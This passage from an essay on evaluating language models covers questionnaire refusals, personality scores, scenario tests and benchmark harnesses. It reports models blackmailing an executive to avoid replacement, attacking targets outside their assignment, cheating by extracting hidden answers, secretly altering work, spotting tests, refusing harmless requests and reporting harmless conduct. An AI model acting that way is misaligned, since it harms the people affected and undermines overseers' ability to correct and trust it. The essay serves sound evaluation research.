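| OpenAI | GPT-4 43%, GPT-4o 36% | GPT-5.4 11%, GPT-5.4-mini 5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 13% | Gemini 2.5 Flash 17%, Flash-Lite 2% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 15% | DeepSeek-V3.2 38% |

The numbers in the two columns are not directly comparable, because the questions, instructions and number of attempts differed, but the order of the models is still informative. Anthropic's model left the most questions unanswered in the earlier study, while its two models in the later study were among those that left the fewest. DeepSeek moved in the opposite direction. So the tendency to refuse questionnaire items doesn't seem to be a lasting feature of a model family.

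The wording of the questions also affects whether models answer them. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote items about observable habits ("I tend to") rather than feelings, and no model refused more than 0.1% of the items. In Shao and colleagues' study, models skipped 27% of the items on emotional stability but fewer than 4% of those on dominance or sadistic impulses.

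Missing answers can distort a comparison, because Shao and colleagues average only the items a model answered. Suppose an emotional stability scale has five items about habits and five about feelings, and two models would both score 4 on the first group and 2 on the second. If one model answers everything and the other refuses the items about feelings, the first averages 3 and the second averages 4. The second then appears more emotionally stable only because it refused those items.

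Shao and colleagues don't claim to know why models left items unanswered. They counted refusals, statements that a question doesn't apply to an AI, and replies that fit none of the options as unanswered. They also limited each reply to 32 tokens, which may have cut off models that explain before answering.

Researchers can reduce refusals by changing the instructions. In Xie and colleagues' study, a short role-playing instruction raised the average rate of valid answers from 70% to 90%. The gain varied widely by model, with GPT-4 rising from 57% to 98% and Gemini 2.0 from 87% to 96%. Xie and colleagues report that the instruction shifted scores only slightly, by an average of 3.3% upward or 2.1% downward. However, they could calculate the shift only for questions that a model had answered both with and without the instruction. The instruction might matter most for questions that a model answered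 only after receiving it, and these have no earlier score for comparison.

### Agreement, flattering answers and the order of options

Some respondents agree with nearly everything. Psychologists guard against this by reversing about half the items, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the extraversion score and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experimenter scores a reversed item as 6 minus the answer.

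This protects the average but can create a false match. Suppose one model answers 4 ("agree a little") to everything. Its ordinary items score 4, its reversed items score 2, and its average is 3. A model that disagrees a little with everything also averages 3, so the two get the same personality score despite giving opposite answers to every question. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages on a standard personality test range from about 2.9 to 3.7, so a model that ignores the content of the questions can still score within the human range.

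Real models show a milder form of this. Contreras describes an earlier experiment with three models in which agreement bias reached 1.5 points on the five-point scale. In another, models shifted their answers toward the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more questions. The more capable models shifted more, apparently because they could infer that they were taking a test. If so, comparing a newer model with an older one partly measures how well each recognizes a personality test.

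Jung and colleagues also reversed the order of the answer options. This has little or no effect on people, but it had a large effect on many of the 17 models they tested. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers to a questionnaire on sexism, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on one about racism. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon had much less effect, and most models kept at least 75% of their answers. The order of options therefore affects some models strongly and others very little, much as the brightness of an arena affects some animals more than others.

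### Whether the scores predict behavior

Despite these problems, a questionnaire score could still be useful if it predicted what a model does. Jung and colleagues tested whether scores for sexism, racism and morality predict behavior, using an established questionnaire and a realistic task for each.

To measure sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women, then counted gender-stereotyped words. To measure racism, they had the models recommend neighborhoods to white and Black users who were otherwise identical. To measure morality, they had the models give advice on dilemmas, then used another model to classify which values the advice supported.

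Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another about as well as they do in people. For example, the correlation between models' rankings on sexism and racism was 0.47. But the scores did not predict behavior in the tasks. The correlations between scores and behavior were weakly positive or negative, and those for racism and sexism were negative. Models with low racism scores tended to recommend neighborhoods more unequally. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on the questionnaire but show more bias in the task.

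Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women or Black people triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. This would explain why the questionnaires agree, since a model strongly trained against openly prejudiced statements would score low on all of them, however biased its letters were. The score would then measure the training rather than the prejudice, much as the tuco-tucos' stable scores may measure something other than fear.

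The tasks may also explain part of the mismatch. Jung and colleagues used only one task per construct, and counting words such as "warm" in a letter is an imperfect measure of sexism. The mismatch shows that at least one of the two measures doesn't capture the intended construct, but it doesn't show which.

Another possibility is that traits designed for people don't describe how models differ. Contreras tested this by writing a questionnaire about things models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. It had 300 items, and 25 models from 17 developers answered each one 30 times. A factor analysis found five groups of items whose scores tended to rise and fall together across models.

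To measure behavior, Contreras had each of the 25 models reply five times to each of 20 ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three language models rated all 2,500. The table gives the correlations across models.

| Trait | What a high score claims | Questionnaire and human ratings | Human ratings and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user and engages | 0.18 | 0.59 |
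| Deference | Stays in scope and withholds judgment | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Original and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers and offers | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between the questionnaire and human ratings was only 0.09. Guardedness is the most telling case because people and model judges largely agreed about which models were cautious, so there was a real difference that the questionnaire failed to detect. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored slightly below average for guardedness on the questionnaire, but people rated its replies almost two standard deviations above average.

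Verbosity is a partial exception, though with only 25 models the correlation of 0.40 could be due to chance. Verbosity scores also had little relation to how many words a model wrote (0.12).

For responsiveness, questionnaire scores agreed much better with the model judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's ratings (0.18). A researcher who checked a questionnaire only against other models' judgments could therefore conclude that it works even if its scores agree poorly with human ratings.

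The human ratings were not very reliable, especially for deference and verbosity, and 20 requests may not bring out every habit. But four of the five correlations remained small after Contreras corrected for the unreliable ratings. Human vocabulary is therefore unlikely to be the main reason questionnaires fail to predict models' behavior. The questionnaire format may be part of the problem, because short four-option scenarios written to measure the same habits as the agree/disagree statements ranked the models in an unrelated order (correlation −0.07).

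### Two languages and two groups of developers

The same model's scores change with the language of the questionnaire. Xie and colleagues translated their questionnaires into seven languages, and in 43 of 112 subcategories the scores differed from the English ones by 5% to 20.2% of the maximum. The largest difference was in Arabic, on a scale measuring how much a person's self-worth depends on God's love.

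Shao and colleagues found that asking the questions in Chinese raised models' scores on purity, loyalty and authority and lowered those on fairness and agreeableness. The size of the shift varied by model, so adding the same constant to every model's score would not correct for it. Refusals also depended on the language. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, left 34% of the questions unanswered in English but only 6% in Chinese.

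A model's score changes with the language of the questionnaire, but it is unclear whether the trait changes too. According to Xie and colleagues, people who speak several languages usually get consistent results across them, so a psychologist would ordinarily suspect the translation. Xie and colleagues used machine translation and checked only samples of it. But a model may also behave differently in Arabic, since it learned Arabic from different text. To find out, researchers would have to compare its behavior across languages.

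Models from Chinese companies left 26% of the questions unanswered on average, compared with 7% for the others. But there were only three Chinese models and six others, and DeepSeek-V3.2 raised the Chinese average considerably. Some pairs of models from different groups were also more alike than pairs within a group. Shao and colleagues call these results exploratory and warn against treating a developer's country as a cause.

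Model profiles are still distinctive. Using both answers and refusals, a computer program correctly identified about 84% of the time which of the nine models had completed a questionnaire, where guessing would give 11%. When trained on only one language, it was right up to 78% of the time in the other. This is good evidence that models differ consistently in how they answer, but it doesn't show that they differ in the traits named on the scales.

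### Invariance between people and models, and between models

Researchers studying measurement invariance can ask whether a questionnaire score means the same thing in a model as in a person and, separately, whether it means the same thing in two models. A questionnaire whose scores mean different things in people and models could still compare models fairly, if all the models differed from people in the same way.

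Sühr and colleagues show that a personality test did not work the same way in a model as in people. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a standard 60-item test 100 times and estimated how strongly each item reflects each trait, which is the loading *b*. They looked closely at the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should reflect only open-mindedness.

| Trait | Loading in 470 people | Loading in 100 runs of GPT-4 |
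|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains. Open-mindedness explains 36% of the variation in people's answers (0.60²) and about 6% in GPT-4's (0.25²). In GPT-4, the item is about as closely related to neuroticism as to open-mindedness.

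This example covers only one item and one model, and it compares loadings without formally testing the difference. The researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time, and they counted refusals as neutral answers. However, Contreras cites a fuller test of the same questionnaire on three models, which also found that the human pattern of traits did not fit.

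This failure means that the human test doesn't work as intended for GPT-4, but the model could still have lasting tendencies that are organized differently from people's. Concluding that it has none would be close to what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism.

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume invariance between models either, but they do not test it. Their example is MMLU, a widely used language model exam that has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Training a model on legal text would raise its average score considerably, but few people would say this had increased its general intelligence. If developers differ in how much they train for a subject, the same average can mean different things in their models.

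Contreras came closest to a test between models by removing each developer's models in turn and repeating the factor analysis. In most cases the five traits hardly changed, and 90% to 100% of the items stayed with the same trait. Verbosity was the exception. Without OpenAI's four models, its loadings had a similarity of only 0.61 to the original ones, where 0.95 or more counts as equivalent. The verbosity items may therefore belong together mainly because of how OpenAI's models answer them.

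This check covers only the loadings, so it can't show whether one family has a higher intercept. If one developer's post-training makes its models call themselves cautious regardless of how they behave, Contreras's analysis would give them high scores for guardedness. The analysis also doesn't estimate *b* separately for each family, because no developer contributed more than four models. Shao and colleagues found large differences between models' scores but did not test whether the scores mean the same thing in each model.

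### What counts as an individual

To estimate a loading, a researcher needs many individuals who differ in the trait. In studies of people or mice, an individual is one person or one mouse. Sühr and colleagues report that researchers don't agree on what counts as an individual for language models, and the choice affects the result of an invariance test.

One option is to treat each run of a model as an individual, as in the GPT-4 example. But all 100 runs come from the same model with the same training. A loading is

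b = Cov(x, t) / Var(t)

where Cov is the covariance, or how far the score and the trait vary together, and Var is again the variance. If the trait is the same in every run, Var(t) is zero and there is no loading to estimate. The answers then differ only because the program picks each token partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature. Comparing such runs with 470 people is like comparing one person's changes of mind with the differences between people, so GPT-4's low loadings are weaker evidence than they first appear.

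GPT-4's answers to 18 items did not vary at all, which suggests that post-training leaves little variety in the characters a model can express, at least in GPT-4. This weakens a possible argument that the trait does vary between runs because a model trained on text by millions of people contains many characters and each run draws one of them.

Other researchers create variety by telling the model to answer as different people, or personas. Jung and colleagues cite a study that did this with 18 models and judged a personality test reliable and valid for eight of them. But the result may depend on which personas the researchers chose. This method also tests whether a model knows that outgoing people tend to be talkative, not how outgoing the model is without a persona. Sühr and colleagues report that personas did not produce invariance between people and models in their earlier work.

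The remaining option is to treat each model as one individual, as Jung and colleagues and Contreras do. This fits how people use the scores, since a company choosing between two models wants to know how each behaves. The drawback is that models from the same developer share training data and methods. Contreras's 25 models include several from the same developers, so they provide less information than 25 independent models would. Jung and colleagues left out factor analysis because it is unclear what a proper sample of models would be.

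Researchers could build a more suitable sample. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can change a model's training and test conditions, which is rarely possible with people. A laboratory could take one pretrained model and post-train many copies of it, varying only how strongly the training rewards cautious replies. If the copies' questionnaire scores rose along with their actual caution, the slope would be an estimate of *b*. Repeating the experiment with a second pretrained model would test whether *b* is the same in both. The experiment would also test the analogy between training and ecology, because the experimenter would know exactly how the copies' training differed.

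## One scenario given to models from different developers

A model's answers to a questionnaire about itself often don't match what it does. A scenario test avoids that problem by putting the model in a described or simulated situation and scoring its actions. Testers now run the same scenarios on models from several developers and publish the results side by side, for example as rates of blackmail or deception. But two models with different training histories may treat the same text as different situations.

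### How a scenario test runs

In June 2025, Anthropic gave one scenario to 16 models from several developers. The researchers told each model that it was Alex, an AI that oversees email at a fictional company, and that its main goal was to serve American interests. Each model learned from the company's emails that an executive planned to replace it that day with a system with opposite goals, and that he was having an affair. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to stop the replacement, for instance by implying that the chief executive and the board were out of reach.

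The model then wrote out its reasoning and could send emails without approval. Another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, classified each transcript as containing blackmail or not, with help from a search for set phrases. Over 100 runs per model, the blackmail rate was 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 15% for GPT-4o and 0% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

Writing such scenarios by hand is slow, so Anthropic released a tool, described in *Petri* (2025), that automates much of the work. A researcher writes a short description of the situation and the behavior to look for. A language model called the auditor then writes the target model's instructions, plays the user, and makes up the results whenever the target uses a tool such as a file search. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Anthropic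 has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What a rate is made of

It's tempting to conclude from 96% and 15% that Claude Opus 4 is about six times as willing to blackmail as GPT-4o. But a run counts as blackmail only if several things happen:

- The model grasps the situation, which includes finding the relevant emails and using its tools correctly.
- It takes the situation as real.
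- It reads its instructions as leaving the decision to itself.
- No refusal rule stops it.
- It has the disposition of interest, here a readiness to harm someone for the sake of a goal.
- The scorer's definition covers what it did.

The scenario uses the blackmail rate to measure a model's disposition to blackmail. If the steps were independent, the rate would be the product of their probabilities. A model that completed each of the other five steps 90% of the time would complete all five in 59% of runs (0.9⁵). If it were disposed to blackmail 40% of the time, it would then do so in only 24% of runs.

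An invented example isolates one step, taking the situation as real. Suppose neither model acts when it suspects that the scenario is made up.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the scenario at face value | 90% of runs | 45% of runs |
| Acts when it takes it at face value | 20% | 40% |
| Rate in the test | 18% | 18% |
| Rate where nothing looks made up | 20% | 40% |

The models have the same score, although B's disposition is twice as strong as A's. The general formula is

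rate = (1 − p)·e + p·d

where p is the share of runs in which the model takes the scenario at face value, d is how often it acts in those runs, and e is how often it acts in the others. This is the straight-line equation from the animal cases, with the disposition d as the construct, p as the loading *b*, and (1 − p)·e as the intercept *a*. Two models that differ in how often they believe a scenario therefore lack metric invariance, however carefully the tester keeps the text identical.

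A third invented model shows that e matters too. Model C believes the scenario in half its runs and acts in 20% of those. It also acts in 16% of the runs where it thinks the scenario is fiction, perhaps because the story seems to call for it. Its overall rate is again 18%, but its disposition is the same as A's.

### Evidence that models differ at each step

Some models misread a scenario or misuse its tools. According to the news outlet iAfrica, Anthropic left OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini out of its main blackmail results because they misread the prompt and made things up. In adjusted tests, o3 blackmailed 9% of the time and o4-mini 1%. In the *Petri* tests, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2, two models with public weights, often got the syntax for using tools wrong. If a model can't send an email, a low blackmail rate is weak evidence about its disposition.

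Whether a model grasps the harm can also vary from run to run. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, had GPT-5.5 work on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company. In one run, it sent investors a payout figure that concealed a payment to the founder, and it never mentioned a problem in its reasoning. In another, it noticed that the figure was misleading and refused to send it. Lynch and colleagues distinguish a model that misses the harm from one that sees it and goes ahead, because the two need different safeguards.

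Models may differ most in whether they take a scenario as real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which eight models each worked through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to attack people or organizations outside its assignment, and how often it stated in its written reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

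| Model | Out-of-scope attack attempted | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

A model's suspicion that a scenario is artificial can raise or lower its attack rate. A model that believes the scenario isn't real may act freely because nobody can be hurt, so Astra's 32% may be higher than its rate on the open internet, though its actions still broke the limits of the task as written. A model that suspects its own conduct is being tested may hold back. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models, which rarely or never attacked, raised it much more often. Järviniemi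 and colleagues therefore can't say with confidence whether the newer models are better behaved or better at noticing such tests.

Estimating p from the written reasoning and then calculating d works only if the model's decision follows from its belief. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether one of its targets was a real person, it often gave invalid reasons for thinking he was simulated. All the invalid reasons they found supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. If a model concludes that a target is simulated because that lets it finish a task, its disbelief is partly a product of the disposition, and correcting for it would remove some of what the tester wants to measure.

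Models also respond to how much independence the instructions seem to give them. Anthropic found that models reported wrongdoing to outsiders much more often when they worked autonomously toward a goal than when they assisted a user. As assistants, they usually just told the user. Some auditors set up the assistant version by mistake and then asked leading questions, which turned the scenario into a test of following instructions. Small changes in wording also matter. Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate rose from 0% to 12% after a small addition to the prompt.

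The scorer is another source of error. In the *Petri* tests, five models each served as auditor and as judge, in all 25 combinations. As a judge, o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, though it mostly agreed with them about other companies' models. Each target's published score is the average of 2,775 judgments, which reduces the effect of these biases but doesn't eliminate it.

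Anthropic says that these scores are rarely useful in absolute terms but that their relative values are generally informative. That is plausible when comparing one model before and after a change, but comparing two companies' models assumes something close to scalar invariance, which was not checked in these tests.

### The specification stress test

Developers write model specifications, documents that set out how a model should behave, and use them in post-training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests to which these documents give no clear answer. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, they had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph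 for a board meeting promising that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half, with no caveats. The model must choose between doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice.

Twelve models answered more than 300,000 of these requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each request, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it), and placed every reply on it. The disagreement in a scenario is

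D = the larger of SD(scores on value 1) and SD(scores on value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across the 12 models. If six models score 6 and six score 3, D is 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement. The models diverged strongly in more than 70,000 scenarios.

Models may respond differently to the same scenario because they have different characters. Claude 4 Opus identified the values that distinguished each model's replies, and these were often shared by models from the same developer. Claude models more often showed ethical responsibility, Gemini and Grok emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. These patterns held across tens of thousands of scenarios, so a quirk of one scenario can't explain them. For some values, such as business effectiveness, the developer made no clear difference, although one model could show the value 4.5 times as often as another.

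The replies may instead differ because the rules are unclear, or because something other than the model's character decides the reply. Zhang and colleagues also provide evidence for this explanation. They had three models judge whether replies from OpenAI's five models complied with OpenAI's published specification. The judges flagged all five models as breaking the specification, or possibly breaking it, in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the five disagreed strongly. Some of those requests seem impossible to answer correctly. If a question could serve either research or harm, answering breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions. The model's choice then reflects how its training happened to settle that contradiction, and it may settle the next one differently.

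Some of Claude 4 Opus's refusals came from a separate filter that Anthropic runs alongside the model to block requests about biological risks. The filter also blocked harmless requests, such as one for a study plan in synthetic biology. Claude 4 Sonnet answered more of these requests. A researcher who treated refusals as a measure of caution would conclude that Opus had a more cautious character than Sonnet, but the difference came mainly from the filter.

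The judges also agreed only moderately about the specification, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of replies, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%.

In the same study, high scores on one measure also reflected different behavior in two models. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each model's reply differed sharply from those of at least nine of the other eleven. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most such replies. Grok's tended to do what the other models would not, such as telling an undecided voter whom to vote for. Claude's tended to be refusals of requests the others treated as harmless.

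On balance, the study is good evidence that model families differ on average in the values their replies express, but it doesn't show why. Zhang and colleagues mention pretraining text, post-training data and specifications as possible sources. A Claude model also assigned the labels, using a list of values seen in Claude's conversations, which may have made some differences easier to detect than others. For a single scenario, the second explanation is often at least as likely as the first.

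### Reports of wrongdoing where there was none

Anthropic used Petri to study when models report their employer to outsiders. Each model worked as an autonomous agent in a fictional organization, on a routine task such as summarizing documents, and found signs of wrongdoing deep in the files. The researchers varied four things one at a time: how independent the model was, whether the organization's leaders were involved, whether the files contained dramatic cues such as a remark that a regulator must not find out, and whether there was any wrongdoing.

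In the version without wrongdoing, the company did something harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. According to the files, the activity was safe, but employees wrote about keeping it quiet. Some models still tried to report it, though less often than they reported real wrongdoing.

Anthropic concludes that models respond partly to narrative patterns in the scenario. In fiction, a secret memo in a company's files often leads to an exposé, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may continue the scenario the same way. On this view, the whistleblowing rate partly measures sensitivity to narrative, an added construct like the lonely chick's distress.

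Models seem to differ in that sensitivity. The dramatic cues had a measurable effect only on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. A scenario full of such cues would therefore raise those two models' rates and leave the others' roughly unchanged, which might look like a difference in moral courage. The experiment supports the idea that one scenario can be a different situation for different models more strongly than the stress test does, because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly.

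A careful human employee might also distrust a memo that calls something safe and asks for silence about it, so some of the reports about clean water may reflect suspicion of the company rather than role-play. Telling the two apart would require a version of the scenario with equally reassuring files and no request for secrecy.

### The same problem in measurements of ability

Two measurements from 2026 show that ability scores can depend heavily on how the tester treats the model, even though ability seems easier to compare than character because a task usually has a right answer.

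The research organization METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and found that it often cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules.

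| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

When a model cheats on a task, it may or may not have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. Excluding such attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider the figure from any of these three rules a robust measurement. The choice of rule would barely change the figure for a model that never cheats, so a comparison between Sol and such a model depends on the rule as well as the models. METR adds that prompts and task wording can change how often a model cheats.

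The other case concerns the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory during a test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its best score was 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own way of managing long conversations. This second harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long.

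The two headline figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with OpenAI's. Depending on the setting, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with OpenAI's. So the harness changes both the score and how much reasoning effort seems to matter, much as brightness mattered for only one species in the earlier invented example.

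OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under those conditions and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and summarized old material. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with retained reasoning, so a neutral harness removes something they normally rely on. The same harness might take nothing away from a model that another company had trained without that feature. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but testing a flock bird alone raises the same problem.

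ARC Prize answers that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard harness compares models under a single minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should succeed under those conditions. OpenAI's harness measures how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports and labels both results.

It is easy to lose track of which harness produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

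### Whether only the raw rate matters

One could reply that users send the same text to every model, so only the raw rate matters. A company choosing an AI to manage its email needs to know how often each candidate would blackmail an executive. It doesn't matter to the executive whether a model held back out of decency, because a filter stopped it, or because it misread the email.

This reply is correct for the situation that was tested, provided the deployed model has the same version, instructions, tools and filters, and can't tell the test from real use. It also explains why a tester shouldn't try to remove every influence other than the model's disposition. For example, a biology student whose study plan is blocked has been refused, whatever the reason. For ARC-AGI-3, by the same reasoning, OpenAI's harness is the better choice for anyone who will use Astra through OpenAI's products.

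The last condition is hard to meet. In the invented example, models A and B both score 18% in the test, but a company that deploys them where nothing looks made up would see rates of 20% and 40%. There is some evidence of such gaps. In a variant of the blackmail experiment, Anthropic told Claude to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test, and it misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore treats realism as a requirement and measures whether models can distinguish test scenarios from records of ordinary use within the institute.

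Raw rates are also poor predictors of what a model will do in other situations. Two tests of whether OpenAI's models go beyond their assignment ranked them in opposite orders.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test: went beyond the authorized target | 48% | 0% |
| UK AI Security Institute's test: attempted an out-of-scope attack | 7% | 32% |

After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI built a test of what a model does when a task is difficult or impossible. The institute's exercises also began after failed attempts at a task. But the tests count different things, and Astra often believed its tool results were fabricated, which may have raised its rate in the institute's exercises. A user who relied on either table alone would pick the wrong model for the other situation.

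Most people who read such rates want to predict whether a model that blackmails in a fictional email system would also mislead a patient or falsify an account. That prediction depends on the model's disposition, so it requires separating the disposition from the other steps. The people who build the tests usually have the same aim. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said that it wanted to understand the models' propensity for harmful action, not how likely such opportunities were to arise in the real world.

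### Graded scenarios and harmless twins

To separate the explanations, a tester has to vary the scenario for each model, as Bitterman varied hunger in fish. For example, the tester can write graded versions that differ only in how much harm an action would do, then compare how each model's rate changes, as Baier and colleagues did with the contrast of the looming disc.

*Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) gives a reason to trust such comparisons even when nobody knows the right answer. It borrows a method from economists who ask people how much they would pay for things with no market price. Because the economists can't check directly whether a stated value is true, they check whether it changes as theory predicts. For example, people should value a larger good at least as much as a smaller one that it contains. Likewise, if a model's harmful actions depend on a disposition to weigh harm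 against its goal, it should take those actions less often as the harm grows. If the rate stays flat, something else is probably producing the actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran a graded test of this kind. They replayed an incident in simulation, adding between one and 16 pieces of information suggesting that the person affected was real and unconnected with the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that going ahead would harm a real person. But it went ahead in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also told it explicitly not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model could say who would be harmed, so a failure to understand this can't easily explain why it went ahead. These results are much better evidence about Mythos 5's disposition than its 60% rate, although the answers and the actions came from separate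 runs.

A harmless twin is a scenario that keeps the surface details of the original but removes the harm, like the clean-water case. The invented figures below show how using one can reverse a comparison between models.

| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the company for dumping waste | 30% | 20% |
| Reports the company for dumping clean water | 25% | 2% |
| Difference | 5 points | 18 points |

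Model D reports wrongdoing more often than model E, but it reports almost as often when nothing is wrong, so its 30% rate mostly reflects the setting, while model E responds to the harm. Harmless twins also help interpret refusals. Zhang and colleagues included a request for computer code that uses "unsafe" types, a normal feature of the programming language Rust. Some larger models refused it, while smaller versions recognized it as harmless. A model that refuses both a dangerous request and its harmless twin may be reacting to a word like "unsafe" rather than to the danger.

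Anthropic's blackmail study had a similar control, in which the emails contained neither a threat to the model nor a conflict with its goal, and no model misbehaved. Finding out about an affair was therefore not enough to make the models blackmail anyone, but the control doesn't show whether they took the threat in the main scenario as real or as part of a story.

One control is seldom enough. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the text of a keynote at a machine learning conference, recommends methods from research on animals and infants and gives a cautionary example. In a 2007 study, infants who watched a puppet climb a hill preferred a character that helped it over one that pushed it down. The researchers had run several controls, but another group later noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scene, and found that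 infants chose whichever character appeared with the bouncing. One of the original researchers disputed this explanation, and a 2024 replication in 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper.

### More scenarios and evidence from inside the model

A tester can also use many scenarios. Suppose model i's rate in scenario j is

xᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bᵢ·tᵢ + qᵢⱼ + error

where qᵢⱼ is the model's particular reaction to that scenario, such as a habit of reporting secretive emails. Over many different scenarios the q terms tend to cancel out. The intercept aᵢ and loading bᵢ do not, because they apply to every scenario. If a model recognizes tests in general, a thousand scenarios will underestimate its disposition as badly as ten.

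The scenarios also must not favor one model. Lynch and colleagues searched for setups that made models misbehave, and adjusted one scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a low rate in another model may only mean that nobody searched for the version that would make it misbehave. A laboratory that tuned its looming disc on prairie mice would have a similar problem with oldfield mice. Lynch and colleagues also ran each model only 20 times per scenario. If a model acts in 3 of 20 runs, its true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%, so they advise against ranking models by these figures.

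*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) gave the same scenarios to 24 models from nine developers and had people rate 100 of the scenarios for plausibility and other qualities. The scenarios averaged 4.17 out of 5 on whether they test the behavior they are meant to test. Such ratings can identify scenarios that people find absurd, but they can't show how a scenario looks to a model, which may notice clues that people overlook. In one Petri transcript, the messages carried dates from 2024, which a model trained on later text could recognize as out of date. The auditor also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users do.

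Evidence from inside the model could test the steps more directly. The easiest kind to obtain is the model's written reasoning, which researchers already use to count how often a model calls a scenario fake or mentions harm. But this reasoning comes from the subject under study, which may suspect a test without writing so, or write a reason that played no part in its decision. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed suspicion in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly changed the team's work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These rates are similar, but the model may also have been suspicious in some of the eight runs where it didn't write so.

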